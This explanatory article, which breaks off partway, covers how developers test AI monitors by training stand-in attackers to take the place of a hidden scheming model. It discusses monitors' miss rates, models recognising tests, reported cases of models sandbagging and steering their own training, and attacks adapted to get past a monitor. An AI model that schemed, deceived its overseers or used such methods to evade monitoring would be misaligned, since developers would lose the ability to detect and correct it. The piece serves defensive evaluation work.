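# Training AI adversaries to test AI monitors: how well they stand in for a scheming model

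## Why monitors are tested against stand-in attackers

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads another AI system's actions and scores how suspicious they are. Companies run monitors over AI agents, which are language models that write and run code, change files and browse the web to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers want to know whether a monitor would catch a capable model that secretly works against them, but nobody has such a model to test with. Developers therefore build or train an attacker to take its place and measure how often the monitor catches it. The attacker they use greatly affects how well this result predicts the monitor's performance against a model that is really working against them.

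### What a monitor does

Agents take far more actions than people could read, and their developers cannot guarantee that they will always behave as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says it is common practice to use another language model to monitor an agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning the agent writes out as it works), or both. Some monitors stop a suspicious action before it takes effect, and others review the record afterwards. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a monitor can trigger an automated safeguard or refer the case to a person.

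The developer chooses a score threshold, and the monitor flags every action that scores above it and lets the rest pass. The miss rate is the share of successful attacks that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the corresponding false alarm rate.

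Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports the false alarm and miss rates of a monitor in daily use. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and the monitor decides which of its actions may go ahead without a person's approval. A quick filter instructed to err towards blocking runs first, then a slower check reviews whatever the filter stopped. Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

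False alarms matter so much because human attention is limited. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions, and in each session replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor stopped 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and a trained reviewer with a short list of flagged cases would probably do better. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to keep that list short.

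Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 actions a day, 50 of which are successful attacks. Its developer has enough reviewers for 100 cases, so it sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of scores. At a miss rate of 2%, the monitor flags 49 of the attacks and misses one, while at 20% it flags 40 and misses ten.

The reviewers get 100 flagged actions either way. In the better case 51 of them are harmless, and in the worse case 60 are, so the false alarm rate barely changes (51 or 60 out of 9,950 harmless actions, about 0.5% or 0.6%). The developer can work out this rate from ordinary operation because reviewers look at every flag. But in the worse case, the ten missed attacks are among 9,900 actions that nobody reads. A reviewer who checked 100 of those at random each day would come across a missed attack about once every ten days, and would then have to recognise it. To measure the miss rate with any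 confidence, the developer needs actions that it already knows to be attacks.

### Why no scheming model is available

Monitors can be tested on real examples of some kinds of dangerous behavior. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it may be overeager and take a step the user never approved, misjudge how much damage a step will do, follow hostile instructions that an outsider has planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. The 52 dangerous actions came from real sessions in which employees had run into overeager agents. Anthropic had no comparable examples of an agent pursuing its own goal, and wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

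The most worrying version of such an agent is a scheming model, which hides goals its developers do not share and behaves well so that it can pursue them later. For example, a coding agent might have a goal that its developers would train out of it if they knew. It could write good code for months, pass its safety tests and gain wider access to the company's systems, acting on its goal only when it judges that it will get away with it.

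*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether training might produce such models, defines schemers slightly more narrowly, as models that perform well in training specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Such a model has to understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, care about consequences beyond the stretch of work that training scores, and believe that scoring well now will bring more power later. A model that only wants high scores may also deceive its developers, but it is not a schemer in this sense.

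Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that the standard training methods of the time would produce a schemer, if used to train a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model that understands its situation. He called this a gut estimate. The main argument for worry is that many different goals would give a model reason to fake good behaviour in training, while far fewer would lead it to behave well honestly. Scheming may be less likely because the extra strategic reasoning it requires may lower a model's performance in training, and because training may keep changing the model's goals however well it fakes good behaviour.

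A scheming model by definition behaves well on tests, as an honest model does, so a developer who wants one for testing a monitor cannot find it by screening models for bad behaviour. Having one by luck would not help much either. If asked to attack the monitor as an exercise, a schemer has strong reason to respond as a well-behaved model would, or to make a poor attempt so that the monitor looks better than it is.

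All this assumes that a model can recognise a test, and models can do this to some extent. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) cites a score of 0.83 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This means that, given one test and one case of real use, the model would correctly judge which was more likely to be the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and is well behind the most capable current models.

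Developers could look for schemers that have turned up by accident among the many reports of suspicious behaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects 698 scheming-related incidents that users reported between October 2025 and March 2026. The paper counts any covert pursuit of misaligned goals as scheming, which includes much that Carlsmith would exclude, such as an agent that hides a botched task but has no plans beyond that task.

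The evaluation organisation METR keeps a shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence. This is mildly reassuring, but a list of known incidents is likely to miss agents that hide well.

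*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* goes further than most in arguing that models can develop hidden test-dependent behaviour without anyone building it in, though it grants that the methods behind this evidence are still disputed. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reported no evidence that deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming, but it dates from the time of GPT-5, some model generations ago. In *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (2026), the forum writer N8 Programs discusses late-2026 models, one of which had tried to steer its own training to preserve its values, while another had deliberately underperformed on safety research. N8 Programs calls these "sparks of scheming", meaning pieces of the necessary reasoning and motive that are too disconnected, or too harmless in intent, to make a schemer. The values case comes close to what Carlsmith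 describes, but it still does not give testers a confirmed schemer, let alone the large and varied set of schemers' attacks needed to measure a monitor's miss rate.

Developers have reasons to test their monitors without waiting for a real scheming model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

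### Red teams and stand-in attackers

Other fields have long had to prepare for opponents they cannot practise against, and they usually do it with a red team, a group that plays the adversary on behalf of the organisation it attacks. The name dates from the early 1960s, when Cold War simulations for the US military used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Computer security adopted the practice, and companies now hire people to break into their networks and report the weaknesses they find so that these can be fixed.

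AI developers also test monitors against stand-in attackers. In 2026 the safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones Anthropic's monitor would miss. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor and reports that its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

A stand-in attacker is an attacker that testers build to take the place of a scheming model. Its attack policy is whatever determines what it does in each situation, which can be a written rule, a set of instructions or a trained model. There are three main kinds of stand-in.

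Testers can write the attacks themselves, setting out step by step what a hostile agent might do, and then show the monitor the resulting record. They know exactly what is in each case and can cover the kinds of harm that worry them most. But the attacks are limited to what the testers can imagine, and a person may not write code or explain a decision the way a model does.

Testers can create a stand-in attacker by telling a capable model, often the one they plan to deploy, to do something harmful during an ordinary task without being noticed. This is quick, and the attacks reflect a model's own style and skill. However, the model has not practiced attacking, and little in its training has prepared it to do so well. It may also refuse or put in little effort.

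Testers can train a model to attack by giving it practice through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If the score is high whenever an attack succeeds and a monitor fails to flag it, the model gradually gets better at getting past monitors. This training costs more than writing instructions and can fail to find any weaknesses, but when it works, it can find ones that no person thought of.

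A trained attacker is often the most demanding of these tests, but it differs from a scheming model, which may never have practiced against the monitor and may be willing to wait before attacking. Anyone relying on the result therefore has to argue that the trained attacker resembles a scheming model in the ways that matter, or at least that it is harder to catch.

The same monitor's miss rate varies with the source of the dangerous actions. The two-stage version that missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. Part of the gap may be chance, since 17% of 52 is about nine actions. Part of it surely comes from the actions themselves. An overeager agent is trying to help, so the monitor has to judge whether the user's instructions authorized the step it took, which is harder than spotting stolen passwords being sent to a stranger's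 server. Anthropic gave a similar warning about the Apollo result, writing that the 7% should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic.

*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, AI Security Institute, November 2026) reported a much wider spread, with the same monitor missing between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks depending on the attack policy. For the monitor that reads 10,000 actions a day and faces 50 attacks, the low figure means one missed attack in ten days, and the high figure means eleven or twelve every day. A developer might reasonably deploy the monitor after seeing the low figure and hold it back after seeing the high one, even though the monitor and its threshold are the same. Each figure is a true miss rate for some attacker. The developer needs the rate for a scheming model, but nobody can measure that directly, so the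 developer has to decide which attacker's figure to use instead.

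## What a stand-in must do for the test to count

Suppose a developer trains a stand-in attacker, runs it against a monitor a few hundred times and finds that the monitor catches nearly all of its attacks. The developer would like to conclude that the monitor would also catch a scheming model. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists a version of this conclusion among the claims that independent evaluators should test from inside AI companies. The claim is that if agents began a rogue deployment within the company, its monitors would detect it.

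The test result alone does not establish this. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examined a similar inference in tests of dangerous abilities, where testers give a model some tasks and treat it as safe if it fails them. They pointed out that these testers assume they have thought of every route to harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions. For monitor tests, Griffin and colleagues write that making a convincing case of this kind is still an open problem.

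### Five premises

To get from "the monitor caught our attacker" to "the monitor would catch a scheming model", a developer needs five premises:

1. Aim: the stand-in seeks the kind of harm that a scheming model would seek.
2. Skill: no plausible scheming model would attack better.
3. Access: the stand-in knows as much about the monitor as a scheming model would, and may try as often.
4. Occasion: the test resembles the monitor's real use.
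5. Sample: the testers ran enough trials.

A monitor test has the wrong aim if its stand-in only steals data while a scheming model would prefer to sabotage safety research. Research on image recognition made a similar mistake. Many papers imagined an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) replied that a vandal could just knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works every time.

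Testers can also choose the right kind of harm but attack too weakly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into harmful behaviour. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

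A stand-in may have less access than a scheming model, which may work inside the company that runs the monitor. If the scheming model helps to maintain the monitoring software, it may have read the monitor's instructions, while a stand-in built by outsiders has to guess them. Developers also often build monitors from their own internal models, so a scheming model might share much of its training with the monitor. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

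OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent case that bears on Occasion. According to the news outlet Transformer, Apollo Research found that the model recognised tests more often, and concluded that its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way about its alignment. Realistic tests are hard to build because the task itself can give them away. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, so a model given such work has reason to suspect a test. A trained stand-in will attack whether or not it suspects a test, but the monitor may catch its attacks more easily than real ones if they leave clues that real ones would not.

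Finally, suppose that the other four premises hold and that one attack in 500 gets past the monitor. A test of 100 attacks has about an 82% chance of showing no misses. An attacker that made 10,000 attempts in deployment would succeed about 20 times.

### Why a successful attack tells more than a failed one

If a stand-in steals a file and the monitor raises no flag, the monitor has a weakness. A single success is enough to show this, whether or not the stand-in was skilful or wanted what a scheming model would want. But it shows the weakness only under the conditions of the test. A stand-in that had the monitor's full instructions may have used a gap that an attacker without them would never find.

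A failed attack shows that the monitor is safe against scheming models only if all five premises hold. A developer who is 90% sure of each premise and treats them as independent should be only 59% sure that all five hold. If any premise fails, the monitor might still be safe, but the test would not have shown it.

Computer security has the same asymmetry. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that people can learn from experience that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, since it may have a weakness nobody has found yet. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works.

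Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* covers a related problem, in which testers try to learn whether a model is a schemer by searching for situations that make it behave badly. If the model responds to an apparent chance of escape with well-chosen hostile actions, that could be very strong evidence of scheming. Finding no bad behavior would be much weaker evidence that the model is not a schemer. By the essay's rough estimate, a clean result might be about twice as likely from an honest model as from a schemer, whereas a developer would want one about 20 times as likely before deploying the model with few precautions. If the developer starts with a 20% suspicion of scheming, the weaker result lowers it to about 11% and the stronger one to about 1%.

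In that search, even bad behaviour can be ambiguous, because honest models make strange mistakes. Successful attacks on monitors are easier to interpret, because testers can check that the harm occurred and that the monitor didn't flag it.

### Defining an adequate stand-in

Let L(M, a) be the expected harm that attacker a does under monitor M before the developer stops it, averaged over the tasks the attacker might receive and any randomness in how the attacker and monitor behave.

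Harm is a better measure here than the miss rate, because some misses do far more harm than others. Suppose one attacker leaks minor files, doing 1 unit of harm with each leak, and the monitor misses 20% of its attempts. Another deletes backups, doing 50 units with each deletion, and the monitor misses 2%. If flagged attempts do no harm, the leaker does an average of 0.2 units of harm per attempt and the deleter does 1 unit, although the monitor misses leaks ten times as often.

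A stand-in t is adequate for monitor M if

L(M, t) ≥ L(M, s) for every plausible scheming model s.

If the developer can tolerate harm up to some level h, and the stand-in does no more than h, then no plausible scheming model does more than h either:

L(M, s) ≤ L(M, t) ≤ h.

Aim, Skill, Access and Occasion are reasons to believe that the stand-in does at least as much harm in the test as a scheming model would do in deployment. Sample is a reason to believe that the testers have measured that harm accurately. A stand-in can meet the definition without satisfying every premise, because an advantage in one area can make up for a shortcoming in another. For instance, a stand-in that is less skilled than a scheming model but knows far more about the monitor might still do as much harm.

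Whether a stand-in is adequate depends heavily on which scheming models count as plausible. The developer has to set limits, perhaps by considering only models no more capable than its own best one and assuming that they cannot switch the monitor off. If the limits are too narrow, adequacy is easy to achieve and means little.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, drew a similar distinction for image classifiers. They defined the true risk as a classifier's average loss when each image undergoes the most damaging change within a fixed limit. Computing this is usually impractical, so researchers run a particular attack and measure the loss it causes. The measured loss cannot exceed the true risk, because no attack within the limit can do more damage than the most damaging change. Uesato and colleagues call the difference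 "obscurity". It was very large for one defence, with the classifier getting 75% of images right under the original attack and none under a stronger one.

They compared an attack with the worst possible attack, but a stand-in's adequacy depends on how it compares with plausible scheming models. A stand-in can be adequate without being the strongest possible attacker, as long as it does at least as much harm as any scheming model the developer needs to worry about.

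### Doing as much harm and acting the same way

A stand-in dominates a scheming model under a given monitor if it does at least as much harm as the model would, by whatever means. It resembles the model if it acts as the model would. To be adequate, a stand-in only has to dominate. For example, a stand-in that steals data could be adequate for testing a monitor against models that would plant flaws in code, as long as the thefts do at least as much harm as the flaws would.

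This is convenient, because nobody knows how a scheming model would act. If a stand-in has every option that a scheming model has, and chooses the most harmful, it must do at least as much harm. As Gilmer and colleagues put it, "a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one". A best response to the monitor, meaning an attack policy that does as well as any can against it, would meet this standard by definition.

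A stand-in may have a good option and never find it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to hold up better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. If a stand-in that has read the monitor's instructions does less harm than one that has not, it has probably failed to use that information.

Dominance is enough for testing a fixed monitor, but developers usually want to improve the monitor as well. Suppose harm is measured from 0 to 1 and the developer will accept up to 0.05. Under the original monitor, stand-in t does 0.30 harm, and a scheming model s, which the developer cannot observe, would do 0.20. The stand-in is adequate, and the developer correctly concludes from its result that the monitor is not good enough. The developer then adjusts the monitor until it catches nearly everything t does.

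| Monitor | Harm done by stand-in t | Harm done by scheming model s | Is t adequate? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Tuned on t | 0.02 | 0.20 | No |

The monitor has learned to recognise the stand-in's attacks, but the scheming model attacks in some other way. The developer therefore measures harm of 0.02 in the test, well within the limit, and deploys the monitor. The scheming model would do ten times that much harm, exactly as much as before the improvement.

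Resemblance would have prevented this, because an attacker that acts like s would also do as much harm as s under the tuned monitor. Partial resemblance would have helped less. If half of s's harm had come from methods it shares with t, and tuning had reduced that half by the same proportion as t's harm, s's total harm would have fallen to about 0.11. The tuning would have been worth doing, but the test would still have made the monitor look more than five times as safe as it was.

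Gilmer and colleagues explain that the order of play matters because an attacker that ignores the defence produces a fixed pattern of attacks, which a defender who moves afterwards can learn from examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing a defence only with the attacks used to train it. Even an attack known as the strongest available is probably no longer the strongest against a defence built to stop it. The improvement Anthropic reported on Apollo's attacks needs the same caution, because it came after Anthropic had seen how those attacks fared.

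The remedy is to test against a fresh adversary, one trained after the defence is final and never used to build it. *AdvSim2Real* (2026), which trained web-browsing agents to resist instructions planted in web pages, recommends testing such agents against adversaries that did not shape their training, and ultimately against one that adapts to the finished agent. In the example above, a fresh adversary that did 0.25 under the tuned monitor would be adequate again, and the developer would see that the monitor still needed work. Go-playing programs trained to resist one attacker have similarly lost to newly trained attackers.

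### Worst-case bounds and realistic estimates

A developer might want a monitor test to give either a worst-case bound or a realistic estimate. A worst-case bound is a level of harm that no attacker within stated limits can exceed. A realistic estimate is the harm to expect from a scheming model, after weighing the forms it might take.

A realistic estimate of harm can be far below an upper bound. Suppose the developer gives a 90% chance that a scheming model would be careless and do 0.02 of harm, and a 10% chance that it would be expert and do 0.30. The realistic estimate is the weighted average, 0.048, which is just under the limit of 0.05. A bound that covers both models must be at least 0.30.

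The argument for a worst-case bound is that an attacker looks for the weak point. Nasr and colleagues argue that worst-case robustness depends on how a defence performs against the strongest possible attacker, one that adapts to the defence and has no artificial limit on computing power. Averages can hide rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker searching for it might find it quickly. With a bound, the developer also doesn't have to guess how likely each kind of scheming model is.

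Against this, Herley argues that security experts too easily pass from what can happen to what will happen. Any newly imagined attack is a reason to add a precaution, but no observation can show that a precaution is unnecessary, so the list only grows and nobody can say which items matter most. Using a different password for every account is sensible advice, but Herley cites a calculation that doing so for 100 accounts with reasonably strong passwords would be like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Similarly, a company whose reviewers can check 100 flagged actions a day cannot guard equally against every imaginable attack, and a realistic estimate would help it decide where they should look.

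The harm a single stand-in causes is a lower limit on the worst case, because a stronger attacker may exist. It is an upper limit on the harm scheming models would cause only if the stand-in is adequate. A realistic estimate also needs probabilities for the different kinds of scheming model, and developers have no record of past cases to estimate them from.

The bound seems the better aim when deciding whether to trust a monitor to oversee a very capable model, provided the developer states the limits and keeps them plausible. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a proposed outline for arguing that a model cannot enable serious cyberattacks, suggests matching the testers' effort to the attacker they fear. Modest effort may be enough for unsophisticated attackers, but the most sophisticated ones require a thorough search using the best available methods. A scheming model capable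 enough to worry about would be among the most sophisticated attackers.

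## The strongest possible attacker and the one a search finds

The ideal stand-in would be a best response to the monitor, meaning the strongest possible attacker against it, but developers have to search for one and may find a weaker attacker instead. Game theory has precise terms for the difference, and researchers have measured it in games small enough to solve exactly.

### Best responses and exploitability

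If the attacker's score in a monitor test is the harm it does, L(M, a), and the developer's score is −L(M, a), the test is a zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. A real scheming model would probably not want harm for its own sake, but an attacker that does is the right one for a worst-case bound.

The game value, V, is the expected harm when both sides play as well as possible:

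V = min over M of (max over a of L(M, a)) = max over a of (min over M of L(M, a)).

In the first expression, the developer picks a monitor and the attacker responds with the most harmful attack on it. In the second, the attacker picks an attack first and the developer responds. Going second is normally an advantage, but that advantage disappears and the two expressions become equal if each side may choose at random among its options and the other side knows only the probabilities.

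An attack policy b is a best response to monitor M if

L(M, b) ≥ L(M, a) for every attack policy a.

The exploitability of M is the extra harm that a best response does, compared with optimal play on both sides:

E(M) = L(M, b) − V.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages this quantity over both players, but only the developer's side matters when testing a monitor. An exploitability of zero means that no other monitor would allow less harm when attacked by a best response to it. The monitor may still be unsafe, because V itself may be high. A developer with a harm limit h therefore has to compare h with L(M, b), the full harm done by a best response.

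### An inspection game

Suppose an agent can send stolen data out of a company by email, by file sharing or through a code repository. Each day the developer secretly picks one channel at random to audit. The audit always stops an attack through that channel, and attacks through the other two always succeed. The developer worries most about email and audits it half the time.

| Channel | Chance of an audit | Chance that an attack succeeds | Success minus game value |
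|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Email | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.167 |
| File sharing | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.033 |
| Code repository | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.133 |

If the developer audited all three channels equally often, every attack would succeed with probability 2/3. No audit plan can do better, because the three audit probabilities add up to 1 and at least one channel must therefore have a probability of 1/3 or less. An attacker that uses this channel succeeds at least 2/3 of the time. The game value is therefore 2/3, or 0.667.

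The attacker's best response to the developer's actual plan is to use the code repository every time, which succeeds with probability 0.8. The plan's exploitability is 0.8 − 0.667 = 0.133.

Suppose the developer trains an attacker instead of working this out. The attacker happens to try file sharing early, succeeds most of the time and never explores the code repository enough to learn that it is better. The developer measures a success rate of 0.7 and calculates an exploitability of 0.033, a quarter of the true figure. The audit plan looks almost perfect, so the developer sees no reason to change it.

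This error can only go one way. By definition, no attacker does more harm than a best response, so for any attacker a that a search finds,

L(M, a) − V ≤ E(M).

The result of a search is therefore a lower bound on exploitability. Luck in a small sample can push the measured rate above the attacker's true average, but more trials correct that. If the attacker is stuck on the wrong channel, more trials only give a more precise measure of its success on that channel.

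An attacker stuck on email would give an exploitability of −0.167. True exploitability is never negative, so this result would show that the search had failed. Developers of real monitors can rarely make this check, because they don't know the game value.

### Training an attacker against a fixed defender

Training two players at once is difficult because whenever one improves, the other faces a different problem. Keeping one player unchanged removes this difficulty. If a monitor's instructions, threshold and underlying model stay the same, it flags any given action with a fixed probability, so for the attacker it is just another part of the environment.

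This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner. A best response is defined as the policy with the highest possible average score in this environment, so testers can look for one with standard training methods.

These methods may still not find the strongest possible attacker. Computing a best response exactly requires working through every situation that could arise. Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points at about 10^14 for limit Texas hold'em with two players, which makes the calculation barely feasible. The more complex no-limit form has about 10^160 and Go about 10^170, too many for an exact calculation. An agent that can write any code and run any command has even more options. Reinforcement learning samples only a tiny part of such a space and improves only on what it happens to try.

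### How much of the weakness a learned attacker finds

Timbers and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a general-purpose attacker for two-player games and measured how close it came to a best response. The attacker starts with an untrained neural network and plays against a fixed opponent. The network uses what the attacker can see of the game to estimate how well the attacker will do and which moves are worth exploring.

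Before each move, the attacker runs a search. It first guesses what it cannot see, such as the opponent's cards. Because it has the opponent's full strategy, it can make these guesses with exactly the right probabilities. For example, if the opponent raises only on strong hands, the attacker guesses only strong hands after a raise. From each guess, it plays the game forward in simulation. The network suggests moves and, if a simulation stops before the game ends, estimates the result. In the card and dice games, the attacker ran 800 simulations per move, concentrating on moves that had done well in earlier simulations.

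The attacker then makes a move that the simulations favoured. After the game, the network trains on the result and on how often the search tried each move. A better network makes the next search more accurate, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

The attacker knows exactly how its opponent would play any hand, though it never sees hidden cards. A stand-in attacker would have similar knowledge of the monitor if it could run its own copy as often as it liked.

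The first tests used Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. Both games are small enough that a best response can be computed exactly. The opponents were a player that moved at random and an agent trained by a standard reinforcement learning method, which was slightly more exploitable than the random player. The learned attacker recovered between 86% and 99.6% of the true exploitability in Leduc poker and between 94% and 97% in Liar's Dice.

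The highest figure came from a version of the attacker that stores a separate estimate for every situation, which is possible only in small games. The lowest came from the neural network version, which can scale up. Even in a game that can be solved exactly in 30 millionths of a second, the neural network version missed about 14% of the random player's weakness.

Timbers and colleagues also had the trained agent play a nearly optimal opponent. The opponent won, but only 30% as much as a best response would have in Leduc poker, and 87% as much in Liar's Dice. Optimal play protects a player against every opponent, but it doesn't seek out a particular opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the optimal strategy is to choose at random, which only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. A stand-in can also be an excellent all-round agent and still fail to exploit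 most of a monitor's weaknesses.

Timbers and colleagues also compared the learned attacker with local best response in a larger game, Texas hold'em with four kinds of bet. Local best response is a hand-built method used by poker researchers. It estimates which cards the opponent holds, looks a short way ahead and judges each position by a simple rule written for poker. It had already found weaknesses in surprisingly many winners of the main computer poker competition. The opponents were deliberately naive so that their true exploitability was known.

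| Opponent | Share of exploitability found by the learned attacker | Share found by local best response |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response works well against a player that always calls because it assumes that any opponent will call for the rest of the hand. Beating a random player takes planning several steps ahead, which local best response does not do. The learned attacker does plan ahead, but it had no built-in knowledge of poker and learned only part of the strategy that beats the player that always calls.

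A tester with only one of these methods would have badly underestimated one of the three opponents. Running both and keeping the higher result recovers at least 98.9% in every case. This is valid because the higher of two lower bounds is still a lower bound. It works well here because the methods have different weaknesses. With two attackers trained in nearly the same way, the second might improve the result little.

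Local best response also showed the warning sign that Gilmer and colleagues called hardness inversion. It sometimes did better when it was limited to a shorter list of bet types, even though the longer list included all of them.

### When a search finds nothing, or finds a technicality

Timbers and colleagues then tried the learned attacker on AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. They trained their own versions for chess and Go. The true exploitability is unknown in both games, so these tests show only what the attacker could find.

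In chess, the attacker beat an early version of AlphaZero, saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions saved after 100,000 steps or more. Timbers and colleagues believe the attacker had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against these later versions. Yet the opponent was far from perfect. At full strength, it could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but not at any higher level. Similarly, if a developer's attacker never gets past a monitor, the monitor may be very good, or the attacker may never have had the first success it needed to improve.

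The Go result was the opposite. AlphaZero won every game against two established Go programs, but the attacker learned to beat it reliably. When AlphaZero had more time per move, the attacker took longer to find the weakness but still found it. Timbers and colleagues suggest using the time an attacker needs to find a weakness as a second measure of strength. A program that always resigns can be as exploitable as a strong program that loses to one clever line of play, although the strong program is much harder to beat.

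The attacker won at Go by exploiting the way computers score the game. It kept playing until the board was nearly full, AlphaZero passed because it rated its position as winning, and the computer then counted the attacker's doomed stones as alive. Human players would have removed those stones and given AlphaZero the game, so the weakness was real under the rules of the test but would not matter in a game between people. Later attacks on much stronger Go programs led to a similar dispute over scoring. People testing monitors therefore have to check that a successful attack would do actual harm, not just register as a success in the scoring software.

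### Static and adaptive attacks

Timbers and colleagues trained each attacker against the opponent they were measuring. Many security tests instead use static attacks, which are fixed in advance without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence.

Suppose every recorded attack in the inspection game used email, and the developer responded by auditing email every day. A test on the recorded attacks would give an attack success rate of 0%. But an attacker that knew the new plan would switch to file sharing and succeed every time.

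The standard definition of an adaptive attack in machine learning comes from research on image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe it as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who uses that knowledge. They also recommend that testers who run several attacks take the best attack for each image and then average over the images, rather than average each attack over all the images and report the best one.

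Let S(a, x) be 1 if attack a succeeds on case x and 0 if it fails. Then

average over x of (max over a of S(a, x)) ≥ max over a of (average over x of S(a, x)).

Athalye and colleagues write this in terms of the classifier's accuracy, so they take a minimum instead of the attacker's maximum. The order matters in the same way.

Suppose a tester tries two attack methods on the same 100 tasks. One gets past the monitor on 20 tasks and the other on 15 different ones. Averaging over the tasks and then taking the better method gives a success rate of 20%, while taking the better method for each task and then averaging gives 35%.

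The higher figure, 35%, is correct for an attacker that can tell which method suits which task, or that can try both without being stopped after a failure. An attacker that has to choose blindly and gets only one try would succeed at most 20% of the time. For that attacker, 35% is an upper limit with these two methods, though it might exceed it with methods the tester never tried.

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. They defeated six completely and one partly. All seven shared a flaw that had misled their designers. The usual way to attack an image classifier is to follow the gradient, the direction of change that most quickly increases the classifier's error. These defences made the gradient useless or misleading. Like the attacker that never won at chess, the search had no useful signal to follow, so it stalled even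 though damaging changes to the image still existed.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a stalled search. One is that random guessing finds successful attacks where a careful search does not. Another is that the attack sometimes fails even when the attacker may change the image as much as it likes, since an attacker with no limits should always win. A similar check for a monitor test would be to switch the monitor off and see whether the stand-in can complete its attack. If it can't, its failures with the monitor on are weak evidence that the monitor works.

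By 2020 nearly all new defences for image classifiers came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen of them and defeated them all, although the researchers who proposed them had tried adaptive attacks on almost every one. Those researchers had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. But no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that people have to tailor adaptive attacks to each defence by hand.

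That history is a reason to treat "adaptive" as a description of how testers made an attack, not how strong it is. An adaptive attack is still only what one search found, so its strength is a lower bound on that of the strongest possible attack.

### Static and adaptive tests of language models

Language models can now do much of the tailoring. An attacker model generates an attack and revises it based on the target's response, often hundreds of times.

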